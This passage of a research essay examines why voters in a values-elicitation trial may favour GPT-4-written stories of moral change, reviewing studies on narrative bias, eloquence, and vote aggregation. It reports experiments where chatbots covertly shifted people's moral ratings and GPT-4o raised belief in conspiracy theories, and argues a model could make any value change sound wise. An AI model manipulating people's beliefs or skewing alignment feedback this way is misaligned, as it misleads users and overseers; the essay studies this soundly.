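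Real stories of growth may also follow the pattern too neatly. *A hero's journey tale* (Boals, King and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the growth that trauma survivors report from genuine growth, and suggests that survivors may report growth partly because their culture expects it. The trial paper proposes replacing the machine-written stories with participants' own accounts of how their values changed. Those accounts would contain real events, but participants might still have shaped them into stories of improvement.

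### The belief in a good true self

Readers of *A Christmas Carol* tend to feel that the generous Scrooge of the last chapter is the real one and that the miser was a kind of mistake. A story about a generous man who became a miser would more likely read as the loss of his real self, even though he would have changed just as much as Scrooge did.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this habit with short descriptions of people who had changed for the better, for the worse or in a morally neutral way. In their first study, about 130 participants had to imagine someone different from them in almost every respect, then say whether the change reflected that person's true self or only a surface self. They attributed the change to the true self much more often when it was for the better.

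In their second study, Newman and colleagues used participants' politics to determine which changes they would consider improvements. Some changes brought a person closer to liberal values and others closer to conservative ones. Participants saw relatively more of the true self in changes toward the values of their own political side. A third study concerned someone torn between homosexual desires and a belief that homosexuality is wrong. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to locate the person's true self in the belief and less likely to locate it in the desires.

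In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. They report the effects as partial eta squared, the share of variation in answers that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors in the design.

| Effect on seeing the true self in a change | Original | Replication |
|---|---:|---:|
| Better or worse change, choosing between true and surface self | 0.39 | 0.20 |
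| Better or worse change, rated on a scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Match between the change and the reader's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The effect of good and bad changes shrank but remained large. The political effect, whose margin of error almost reached zero in the original study, grew much larger. Lee and Feldman had altered that study by using a finer rating scale and letting participants call themselves independent instead of forcing them to pick a side. This may have removed some noise, but it seems unlikely to explain all of the increase. Even so, readers' own politics affected which changes they regarded as authentic in two independent samples.

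None of these participants judged wisdom, so it is an inference that a value that seems authentic will also seem wise. The inference seems small for transition stories in particular. To write one, GPT-4 first had to state what both values were really about, and the narrator then discovers a better way to get what they had wanted all along. A reader who believes that people are good underneath will easily accept such a discovery when the new value seems good.

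The same habit may affect how readers take the narrator's supporting details. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses other judgments that depend on the observer's own morals, including judgments of what a person values and whether the person is happy. Readers who approve of the new value might therefore be more easily convinced by a narrator who reports feeling more fulfilled, while readers who disapprove could conclude that the narrator isn't really happy.

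Unlike the taste for redemption, this belief doesn't appear to be especially American. Lee and Feldman cite research that found it in different cultures and age groups, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity. They also found that participants were slightly more inclined to see the true self in changes they thought society approved of, with correlations mostly between 0.07 and 0.30. Voters could therefore favour a new value they think society approves of without having thought much about it.

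### Converts as persuaders

The narrator of a transition story is a convert, and campaigners value converts. Former opponents of vaccination speak in favor of vaccines, and former Republicans appear in Democratic advertisements. A convert may seem more trustworthy because admitting a mistake is embarrassing and may lose them friends. The contrast with the old opinion may also make the arguments for the new one look stronger.

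Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, tried to find out which explanation is right. They used a 2013 speech by Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and later changed his mind. They cut the speech into three videos and showed each of 727 American adults one of them.

The first video was 90 seconds long and contained only the case for the crops. Lynas said that they need less insecticide, they bring farmers in poor countries billions of dollars, farmers want them enough to have pirated them, and the technology is safer and more precise than ordinary breeding. The second video was about as long, but he began by describing his earlier beliefs on those four points and calling them myths. In the third, which was more than twice as long, he also explained how he had changed his mind. He had realised that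 he was defending the science on climate change while rejecting it on crops, and this led him to read the research.

Both conversion videos raised ratings of the arguments' strength by 0.28 on a seven-point scale, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Neither reliably raised Lynas's credibility. In a statistical model that also included ratings of the speaker, higher argument ratings accounted for a rise of about 0.15 in a combined measure of favourable attitudes to the crops (standard deviation 0.75). Lyons and colleagues conclude that conversion messages persuade through their arguments and not through trust in the convert.

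The effect on attitudes was smaller than that figure implies. The model also estimated each video's direct effect, apart from ratings of the arguments and the speaker, and both were slightly negative. Adding the direct and indirect effects gives a total of about 0.08 for the short conversion video and 0.13 for the long one, or between a tenth and a sixth of a standard deviation. Participants reported their attitudes before they rated the arguments, so some may have called the arguments strong because they already agreed with the conclusion.

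A larger problem is that the conversion videos differed from the first in two ways, by featuring a convert and by raising and rejecting the opposing claims. Earlier research had found that messages that rebut objections persuade better than one-sided ones, whoever delivers them. The experiment had no speaker who rebutted the four myths without ever having believed them, so we can't tell whether the conversion mattered. In a statement from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Lyons himself credited the message's two-sided nature. The comparison was also imperfect because 54% of those who saw the first video said that Lynas had changed his mind.

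The long video gave viewers a reason to think that Lynas had changed his mind well, by noticing an inconsistency and reading the evidence, but they rated the arguments no stronger than viewers who heard only that he had changed it. If wisdom votes worked the same way, a story's account of what the narrator learned might influence voters less than the bare fact that the narrator had once believed otherwise. That would be a problem for a method that relies on voters to assess the learning. But nobody in the crops experiment had to judge whether Lynas had become wiser, and a voter who does have to judge that presumably pays more attention to how he changed.

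Other experiments had mixed results. Lyons and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment in which speakers who had abandoned their organisation's position seemed more trustworthy than those who kept to it, and a 1975 experiment in which people rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller. In *Re-Routing Persuasion*, Conlin, Kumble and colleagues showed unvaccinated American adults conversion messages about COVID-19 vaccines. Compared with one-sided messages, these improved attitudes to vaccination but did not directly reduce resistance to getting vaccinated. According to KU News' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations*, the researchers think readers first recognised themselves in the convert and then examined the arguments more closely.

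A transition story resembles a two-sided message, but it doesn't always present the arguments for the other side. Lynas stated each of the opposing claims before rejecting it, whereas the astronomy narrator gives hardly any argument for discipline. Readers may still feel they have heard both sides, because the narrator used to live by discipline.

### Sequences that get better

People also like things to improve over time, even when the total stays the same. The economists George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed this with free dinners in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993). Most of the Harvard students they asked preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. When only the French dinner was on offer, 80% of those students wanted it in one month rather than in two. When they were offered both dinners, a month apart, 57% chose to have the Greek one first. Many of the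 students who were impatient for the French dinner on its own were willing to postpone it so that the better dinner came last.

Loewenstein and Prelec think people enjoy looking forward to the best part of a sequence, and feel a later, worse outcome as a loss because they have got used to something better. A story that moves from a tiring life to an absorbing one gives readers a sequence that improves, though at second hand. Readers may find this satisfying, and could mistake their satisfaction for approval of the change.

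This source of bias is weaker than it first appears, because a sequence can only improve if one item is better than another. The students already knew which restaurant they preferred. A voter with no opinion about curiosity and discipline sees an improvement only if the text suggests one, as the narrator's exhaustion does in the astronomy story. Without that detail, the voter may see no improvement to enjoy. The students could also look forward to a good dinner, and there is no obvious equivalent when judging somebody else's past.

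### A question that invites a yes

Voters could favour the later value even if the story had no effect, because the trial asked whether the person became wiser, and some people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It may come from politeness, or it may occur because a reason to agree usually comes to mind sooner than a reason to disagree.

In their handbook chapter *Question and Questionnaire Design* (2010), Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser summarize measurements of people's tendency to agree with statements. In ten studies that used pairs of opposite statements, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. The two figures would be about equal if answers depended only on people's opinions. In eight other studies, the share who agreed with a statement averaged 14 percentage points higher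 than the share who chose the same view when the question offered both sides.

The ten-point gap is the difference between $\theta + d$ and $\theta - d$, so the pull on each question is about 5 points. The effect is modest, but the evidence for it, unlike most of the evidence on direction, comes from many studies on varied subjects. The effect could also be larger in a wisdom vote. Krosnick and Presser report more acquiescence when questions are difficult and when people are tired. "Wiser" is a difficult word, and participants in the trial had already answered a chatbot's questions about their values before they reached the stories. Nothing in real life depended on their answers, either.

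A question can also suggest an answer by leaving out the alternative. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 1999 whether the best way to ensure peace is through military strength, 55% agreed. When another version offered diplomacy as the alternative, only 33% chose military strength. Some of that difference is acquiescence, and some must come from people who hadn't thought of diplomacy until they read the question. Voters in the trial saw both values cards, which should have made them less likely to overlook the alternative. The four-answer version of the vote was also less leading than the three-answer version, because it included the possibility that the person had become less wise.

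### Why readers might resist an improvement

This suggests that voters will be generous to the narrator's new value, but there is good evidence that people are often slow to believe in moral improvement. Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* describes experiments by Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien on how much evidence people want before they accept that someone's character has changed. In one, an office worker called Barbara sometimes held doors and complimented people, and sometimes jumped queues and gossiped. Participants imagined that her behaviour had become better or worse and said how many weeks the change would have to last before she counted as a changed person. A few weeks of bad behaviour were enough to show decline, but she had to behave well for much longer to show improvement, and participants were no quicker to see improvement if she just gave up her bad habits.

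If voters applied the same standard to transition stories, they would hardly count a single conversation about astronomy as growth. But Barbara's judges were deciding whether a change was real. In a transition story that is already settled, because the narrator reports living by the new value and voters have no reason to suspect a relapse.

Once people accept a change for the better, they seem to admire it. Lewis (2017), in *Heroes and villains*, summarises eight later experiments by Klein and O'Brien on what makes people inspiring. Participants found someone who had given up hard drugs more inspiring than someone who had never taken them, because changing seemed to take more effort than staying the same. Together, the two lines of research imply that the difficult part is persuading people that an improvement has happened, and a transition story does that by stipulating it. The astronomy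 narrator might be admired less than the former drug user, though, because the narrator's change took no visible effort.

How bad the starting point was also matters. In nine experiments, people gave less credit for a good act the worse the actor's past had been, but they judged bad acts as bad whoever committed them. This penalty mostly doesn't apply to transition stories, because their narrators begin with a respectable value.

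People respond differently when new information changes the meaning of an earlier act. In another experiment, 121 people read short scenarios, judged what someone had done, and then learned a detail that put it in a new light. Acts that had looked bad and turned out to be good gained 1.20 points on average, while acts that had looked good and turned out to be bad lost 0.85, so readers revised their judgments upwards more readily. This task is closer to a transition story than Barbara's weeks of good behaviour, because the reader gets an explanation instead of a run of evidence. Readers may need to see many good deeds before they credit someone with improving, yet readily accept a good reason of the kind that stories supply.

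The evidence that fits worst with the idea that converts benefit comes from politics and business. Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky* reports on 15 online experiments in which Tamar Kreps and her colleagues told more than 5,500 Americans about leaders who had changed their opinion. Participants saw leaders who had first defended the opinion on moral grounds as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than leaders who had first given practical reasons. They did not see the moral leaders as more courageous or flexible. Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, contrasts these results with the views of the many commentators who had called Barack Obama's reversal on same-sex marriage courageous.

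I doubt that voters will penalize the narrator of a transition story for changing values as much as participants in the experiments penalized leaders for reversing themselves. People may suspect that a leader who reverses is seeking votes or customers, but the astronomy narrator has nobody to please.

People also rely on a leader's promise, whereas the narrator never promised to stay disciplined. The penalty is more likely to appear in stories about loyalty or faith, where leaving the old value can look like betrayal.

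### When the reader dislikes the new value

A voter with strong religious convictions might read about somebody moving from strict observance to a looser, more personal faith. Acquiescence would still favour a "yes", because it doesn't depend on what the question is about, but it would probably have less effect on a voter with such a firm opinion.

Readers' preference for redemption stories should also survive some dislike of the narrator, as long as the narrator ends up happier. The trauma experiments provide limited evidence for this. Participants liked the narrators of sexual violence stories less than the others, yet a growth ending still raised those narrators' ratings by 0.51 points. But the experiments didn't test whether the preference survives dislike of the narrator's new beliefs, because nearly any reader would welcome the growth endings they used. The pleasure readers take in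 an improving sequence is even more fragile, because a reader who thinks the narrator has lost something valuable sees a decline.

Evidence on how converts' stories affect people with a strong stake in the issue is limited. The effect of Lynas's videos didn't depend on whether viewers were environmentalists, but fewer than one in five participants considered genetic modification a very important issue. The unvaccinated adults had more at stake, and their attitudes shifted, but their resistance didn't directly decrease.

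Belief in a good true self would make our religious voter less likely to favor the later value. That voter would tend to see the looser faith as a departure from who the narrator really is, while a secular voter would see the same change as self-discovery. The belief therefore strengthens voters' existing preferences, which Klingefjord and colleagues hoped to get away from by asking about wisdom.

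It would also be hard to detect. Let $d$ now stand only for the pull that works whatever the reader thinks of the new value. Suppose that a share $a$ of voters prefer value B, and that the true-self belief adds $t$ to the "wiser" vote among readers who like the narrator's new value and subtracts $t$ among those who don't. The total pull on each story is then

$$A \to B: \; d + (2a-1)t \qquad\qquad B \to A: \; d - (2a-1)t$$

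With $a = 70\%$, $d = 5$ points and $t = 10$ points, B gains 9 points when the story ends with B, and A gains 1 point when it ends with A. Averaging the two gains gives the 5 points that any later value would receive. The other 4 points stay in the result as extra support for B and look just like a judgment that B is wiser.

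## Eloquence: good writing and machine storytellers

Good prose can also win votes for a value without the result showing that it did. An eloquence effect is a change in judgment caused by how well a text is written, when the reasons in it stay the same. For example, the narrator who traded honesty for convenience might win extra votes because the prose is lucid.

Eloquence differs from good argument, which gives the reader a stronger reason, and from absorption, which is a state of the reader. A critical reader who never gets lost in a story can still find its last sentence neat and mistake the neatness for insight. Polishing a sentence often also improves the reason it gives, so the cleanest experiments make changes too small to add a reason.

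### Why easy reading can feel true

In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) gave people unfamiliar sayings, some in their original rhyming form, such as "Woes unite foes", and others with one word changed to remove the rhyme, such as "Woes unite enemies". People found the two forms equally easy to understand but thought the rhyming ones were more accurate.

A second paper, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), found the same with sayings such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals". The advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning, so readers who know to look for eloquence can partly resist it. According to PsyPost, mirrored phrases such as "all for one, one for all" also seem more accurate than paraphrases that break the pattern.

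The usual explanation is processing fluency, the feeling of ease or difficulty of a mental task. Under this theory, as *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* explains it, people learn over time that ease tends to go with truth, so they treat ease as a sign of truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Reber and Schwarz printed true and false statements in black or yellow ink on white. People called the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more often than that, whether or not they were true.

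Ease of reading may affect moral judgments too. In *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*, Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009) had people read about a series of moral violations in clear or difficult type. People judged a violation less wrong when it was easier to read than the earlier ones had led them to expect. Each participant in the Moral Graph Elicitation trial read three transition stories. If these stories work the same way, a well-written one could benefit from following two awkward ones.

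There is little replication evidence for these effects. Many studies examine repetition, but *Processing of veracity cues* notes that few examine how easily people can read the print. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a public record of repeat experiments, lists one successful replication of the finding that people prefer others whose names are easy to pronounce, and one failed replication of a study in which visual contrast made moral judgments more extreme. That study wasn't about ease of reading, but the failure is a reason to doubt that the look of a page affects moral judgments much. Readers of unfamiliar sayings also have little to judge by except the wording, whereas most voters know something about discipline.

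### What wins when people compare AI answers

Chatbot arenas have collected far more votes on machine-written text than any wisdom vote has. In an arena, a user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In 2024, researchers adjusted the ranking in one arena, LMArena, for the length and formatting of the answers. Some models changed position, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they had removed a bias or a sign of quality.

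In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They estimated how each feature of an answer changed its odds of winning, controlling for the other features and for which of 116 models wrote it. The table gives the change in odds when one answer exceeds the other by one standard deviation on a feature. The last column applies that change to a vote that would otherwise split evenly.

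| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Resulting share of the vote |
|---|---:|---:|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| More headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |

These shifts are modest. The stories in the trial were plain text without bold or headings, so the relevant features are vocabulary and length. Length was associated with winning much more strongly among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%), and a transition story is short. Standard readability scores made hardly any difference, which fits poorly with the idea that people simply reward whatever is easiest to read.

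In conversations that had gone beyond a single question before the vote, the link with bold text fell from +15.8% to +3.1%, while the link with vocabulary fell only from +16.2% to +13.7%. Perhaps people who engage more with an answer are less swayed by its formatting but still respond to its wording. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

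None of this shows that style affects votes, because a better model may both write more varied prose and give better answers. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but the adjusted rankings didn't agree better with independent tests of the models' abilities. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation and keeps the content fixed could settle the question. The arena's organisers add in *compar:IA* (2026) that some users may not read both answers carefully.

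*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) comes closer to such an experiment. It had people compare scientific texts with paraphrases that a language model had written to improve them. Readers favoured the paraphrases for clarity and excitement by a moderate margin, though they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. A model can therefore often make the same material more attractive. But the readers were rating the writing, so the result doesn't show that they believed the paraphrases more.

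### The sound of certainty

Stated certainty can also influence people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants made decisions with advice from an AI system. Those given no explanation rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.88 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. The difference was small but statistically significant across the whole experiment. Adding an explanation made no difference to confidence.

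Other experiments found larger effects. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by about 6 or 7 percentage points but raised their confidence by far more than this justified. Also showing them the model's confidence made them even more overconfident without making them significantly more accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. When the model was wrong and gave an explanation, only 17.2% of participants' answers were correct, fewer than when it gave none.

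The two papers disagree about explanations, perhaps because their tasks and explanations differed. Both used questions with correct answers, so the researchers could see when confidence exceeded accuracy, which they couldn't do with votes on which values are wiser. The narrator who discovered astronomy is certain throughout and never wonders whether the enthusiasm will last.

### How one value gets the better sentences

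Unlike arena voters, who compare two texts, a wisdom voter reads one text about two values, and the writing may be better for one than the other. The trial's published story has 35 words about discipline and 78 about curiosity. The discipline part summarises a habit over an unspecified period and mentions no particular day, place or person. The curiosity part has a conversation with a friend, a subject and a mind "buzzing with questions". It also includes the closing reflection, which turns one pleasant experience into a general lesson.

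The way GPT-4 prepared the story makes this imbalance likely. It first answered five prompts, and four of the answers explained what curiosity added or did better. It therefore had plenty of material for a scene about the new value and almost none for one about the old value.

The difference in style starts even earlier, on the values cards. Every item on the discipline card repeats the word "discipline" or "disciplined", so the reader learns to look for "strategies for instilling discipline" and little else. The first item on the curiosity card is about the moment somebody's eyes light up. Voting on the cards alone would remove the narrator, but curiosity would still have the more vivid description.

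Describing both values equally vividly wouldn't necessarily make the story fair. Suppose the narrator described the old life like this: "I got up at six, worked through the list on the fridge, looked at the marathon runner pinned above it, and by Thursday was too tired to care." This version has the same routines, role model and exhaustion as the original, but in more concrete detail. Discipline would probably lose votes, because the exhaustion is more vivid too. Vivid prose strengthens whatever the story includes, so it would help discipline only if the story included something good about discipline.

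### Language models against human persuaders

Having people write the stories would not clearly reduce the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared persuasion by language models and by people. Across 12 comparisons, the models were more persuasive by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. If a human-written message persuaded half its readers, a model's message would persuade about 51%, with a margin of error from 48% to 54%.

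This result doesn't measure how persuasive either kind of message was compared with no message. Results also varied a good deal, and about three-quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the experiments. When Hölbling and colleagues considered topic, model and format together, models did better in conversations than in single messages. But the researchers made five such estimates from only 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may fit chance patterns in the data.

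Seven of the comparisons used single messages, as the trial did. Across the studies, people's messages tended to be more vivid and personal, while the models' relied more on analysis and information. Klingefjord and colleagues would like to replace GPT-4's stories with participants' own accounts, which could therefore be more eloquent.

### Stories that machines have written

Two of the 12 comparisons came from research on health stories written by GPT-4, with 348 and 386 participants. More recent work on machine-written narratives has had mixed results. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalised letters about climate change on American parents. The letters increased the parents' empathic concern but had no consistent effect on their behaviour. The lack of a consistent behavioural effect is only limited reassurance, because a voter can answer "wiser" without changing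 their behaviour.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gave people an AI system's predictions, with or without a narrative explanation from a language model. The narratives made people follow the predictions somewhat more often but didn't substantially change the accuracy of their decisions, however persuasive they were. Early signs suggested that the most persuasive narratives made decisions worse. This suggests that a story could also increase agreement in wisdom votes without improving judgment.

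The kind of story may matter more than its polish. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) found that machine-written stories about civic issues earned more respect and trust when they were grounded in experience than when they were mostly opinion. About 39% of people who read the experience-based versions suspected that a machine had written them, compared with 28% of those who read control texts written without AI. Some participants were upset to learn that AI had written the stories.

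A transition story takes the same trusted form, since the narrator reports an experience and draws a conclusion from it. But in the trial, GPT-4 invented the experience, so a voter who trusts the story as testimony is crediting the new value with evidence that doesn't exist.

### Advice that worked without an argument

If a model's influence came mainly from eloquence, its advice should lose much of its force without the accompanying prose. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this on 1,269 people. Participants read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, then judged whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge in a version of the trolley problem's Push case.

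Krügel and colleagues randomly varied whether the advice was for or against pushing, whether it included ChatGPT's argument, and whether it appeared to come from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor. The table shows how many people then thought pushing was right.

| Apparent source | Argument included | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
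| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Including an argument made no reliable difference, although participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible with one (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without). Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any way out of a painful choice and justify it to themselves afterwards.

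This is evidence against eloquence being the whole explanation for a model's influence, because the bare recommendation worked just as well without the argument's reasons or prose. A transition story contains something like a recommendation, since the narrator reports having changed values and being glad about it. That might sway voters even if the story is badly written, so a high plausibility rating wouldn't show that its reasons persuaded them.

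The experiment is a limited guide to wisdom votes. Nobody judged the dilemma without advice, so it can't show how much each recommendation changed people's opinions. ChatGPT's few sentences may not have been eloquent enough to add anything. The bridge dilemma is also unusually hard, and a voter who reads about a new hobby has less need to escape the decision.

### Two experiments on changing moral views

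In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight wrongs, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. In the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs.

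The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98, then to 6.81 at the follow-up. In the smaller group who also had low ratings, those low ratings rose from an average of 3.19 to 4.44, then to 4.67. The average in the neutral rounds stayed close to its starting point.

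This design is vulnerable to a statistical illusion called regression to the mean. Suppose someone would usually rate an act at 6 but happens to answer 8. Their next answer will probably be lower even if nobody says anything to them. Since the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, this drift would look like successful persuasion. The stable average in the neutral rounds doesn't rule this out, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise would cancel in the average.

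Teng and colleagues deal with this in their supplement by separating the neutral rounds that began above 5 from those that began below it. Neither group's ratings changed reliably over the five minutes, while the ratings the chatbot targeted did. Regression to the mean therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the immediate effect.

The evidence that the persuasion lasted is weaker. Over the following two weeks, the high neutral ratings fell too, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. In the supplement, Teng and colleagues treat this as evidence of lasting persuasion, but it means that the neutral ratings were moving toward the lowered ones. They don't report the most informative comparison, which would be from the first rating to the follow-up, with the neutral rounds split in the same way.

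Any thorough discussion might make an extreme rating more moderate, even without persuasion. The neutral conversations do not rule this out, because participants spent five minutes on the moral question only when the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Randomly assigning the direction of persuasion would have separated the two explanations.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two chatbots they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with their assigned chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

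A harmful act produced the better overall outcome in only half of the dilemmas. Someone who accepts harm only in that half is attending to consequences, while someone who rejects it in every dilemma is following a rule. The researchers used this difference to score the two inclinations separately.

After the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on following rules than people who had talked to the consequence-based chatbot, who scored 0.98 higher on attending to consequences. Two weeks later, these gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean can't easily explain them, because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot and the two groups started out nearly equal.

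A second study, with 274 American participants, added a control group who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Relative to the control group, the rule-based chatbot raised people's inclination to follow rules by 0.77 standard deviations, and the consequence-based chatbot raised attention to consequences by 0.67. Because the control group had no conversation, this comparison alone can't separate the effect of the chatbots' principles from the effect of talking a dilemma over. Comparing the two chatbot groups with each other can separate them, since both groups had conversations.

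The conversations and the scoring used the same dilemmas, so part of the effect may come from people remembering conclusions about particular cases. Lyu and colleagues do report that the shift towards rules was associated with less support for new public policies, such as compulsory organ donation, but that estimate depends on a statistical model of how one change led to the other.

Wisdom voters read one fixed text of about 110 words for each vote, whereas each participant in the first study had about 49 exchanges with a chatbot. Conversation itself seems to help a model persuade. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the assassination of Charlie Kirk. Talking to a model that argued against a participant's conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by about 7 points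 out of 100, compared with an unrelated conversation. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a static list of information did, so the list lowered it by only about 1 point. A story may persuade better than a list, but the large effects of conversation shouldn't be assumed to apply equally to wisdom votes.

### Can a model make any change sound wise?

The Meaning Alignment Institute's old condition that moral reasoning be "hard to counterfeit" suggests a way to test a model that writes these stories. Researchers could give the model many pairs of values, have it write a story of someone moving from each value to the other, and see whether voters find one direction more convincing. Some pairs should include a change that careful judges agree is a loss, such as giving up honesty for convenience. Otherwise, if voters found both directions convincing, the model might only be describing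 two reasonable people who learned different things.

A story in the opposite direction to the trial's example is easy to write:

"I used to follow whatever interested me. I read about astronomy for a fortnight, then about bread, then about knots, and never got past the first chapter of anything. One winter a neighbour lent me her telescope, and I promised to log one star every clear night. By March I could find my way around the sky without a chart. I saw that I needed a routine to learn much from my curiosity."

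This narrator also wanted achievement all along, found out what the old value was missing, and offers an attractive scene as evidence. The story meets the trial's requirements about as well as GPT-4's.

The harm such stories do depends on the gap between the two directions. Suppose that 80% of voters call the narrator wiser when the story goes from A to B, and 40% when it goes from B to A. With fifteen voters on each story, the B-to-A story would win a majority only about 21% of the time, so its edge would usually be left out of the graph. If a better writer raised the figures to 95% and 85%, either story would almost certainly win. A system that showed only one of them would draw its edge in whichever direction the model had chosen, with overwhelming support from voters.

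The same point holds for bad changes. A majority vote is evidence of a gain only if stories about losses win less often than stories about gains. A storyteller who can make any change convincing removes that difference.

No published experiment appears to have run this test on transition stories, but models have passed similar tests in other areas. ChatGPT's advice moved people towards opposite answers to the bridge dilemma, and GPT-4o strengthened either rule-based or consequence-based moral judgments, depending on its instructions. For factual beliefs, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. The ordinary version could do this with its usual safeguards in place.

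The averages in that experiment don't show that arguing for a conspiracy moved many people slightly, while arguing against one moved fewer people but led them to give it up more completely. Arguing for the truth may therefore have had some advantage in producing large changes of mind. A majority vote would miss that advantage, because it counts a slight lean towards "wiser" as much as a firm conviction.

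Models may also narrate some changes more easily than others. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, generated 11,800 stories with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, most of them for particular nationalities, to see whether the model imposed a standard plot. The stories were much alike and favoured stability over change. If a model tends towards one plot, values that fit that plot may get better stories, even when the prompts treat both directions alike. A moral graph could then reflect that tendency.

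Today's models write and reason much better than the GPT-4 used in the 2023 trial. The evidence on whether they are also more persuasive is less direct. When Hölbling and colleagues added studies to their average in order of date, the early ones tended to favour human persuaders, and the later ones brought the models level with them. But the later studies also used more conversation and personalisation, and the newest model covered, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is long out of date.

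A stronger model might also be better at recognising which changes are real gains. The trial's prompts make little use of that ability, because after GPT-4 picks a pair, it only has to give reasons in favour of the change. Given the same prompts, a current model would probably write a more convincing case than GPT-4 did, even for a change it would call a mistake if asked.

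## What happens when biased votes are added up and trained on

Moral Graph Elicitation turns groups of votes into edges and ranks values by those edges, and developers could then train a model on the ranking. One voter who falls for a well-told story does little harm, because adding up votes cancels the mistakes that voters make independently. But if the story sways many voters in the same direction, their mistakes don't cancel and the bias stays in the ranking.

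### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than the individual voters. His result applies when a question has one right and one wrong answer, and voters make errors independently and all have the same chance, above 50%, of being right. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 79% of the time with 15 voters and about 98% with 101.

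Voters' errors are independent when learning that one voter was wrong doesn't change how likely another is to be wrong. Secret voting doesn't guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate can still share evidence, concepts or distractions that push them towards the same answer. Participants in the 2023 trial voted alone, but everyone who voted on a given story had read the same hundred or so words, so if it left out something important, the omission could affect all their votes.

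We could try to save the theorem by applying it to each story separately, because people's votes are nearly independent once we know which story they read. But voters must then be right more than half the time on each story, and that requirement is hard to meet. Voters who are right 60% of the time across all stories could still be mostly wrong about a misleading one.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved that in this situation, larger groups still do better if voters are more often reliable than unreliable, but accuracy levels off below 100%. The limit is the share of cases in which circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither answer. If 70% of stories led most readers to the right answer, 20% misled them and 10% left them evenly split, the limit would be 75%, even with a million voters per story.

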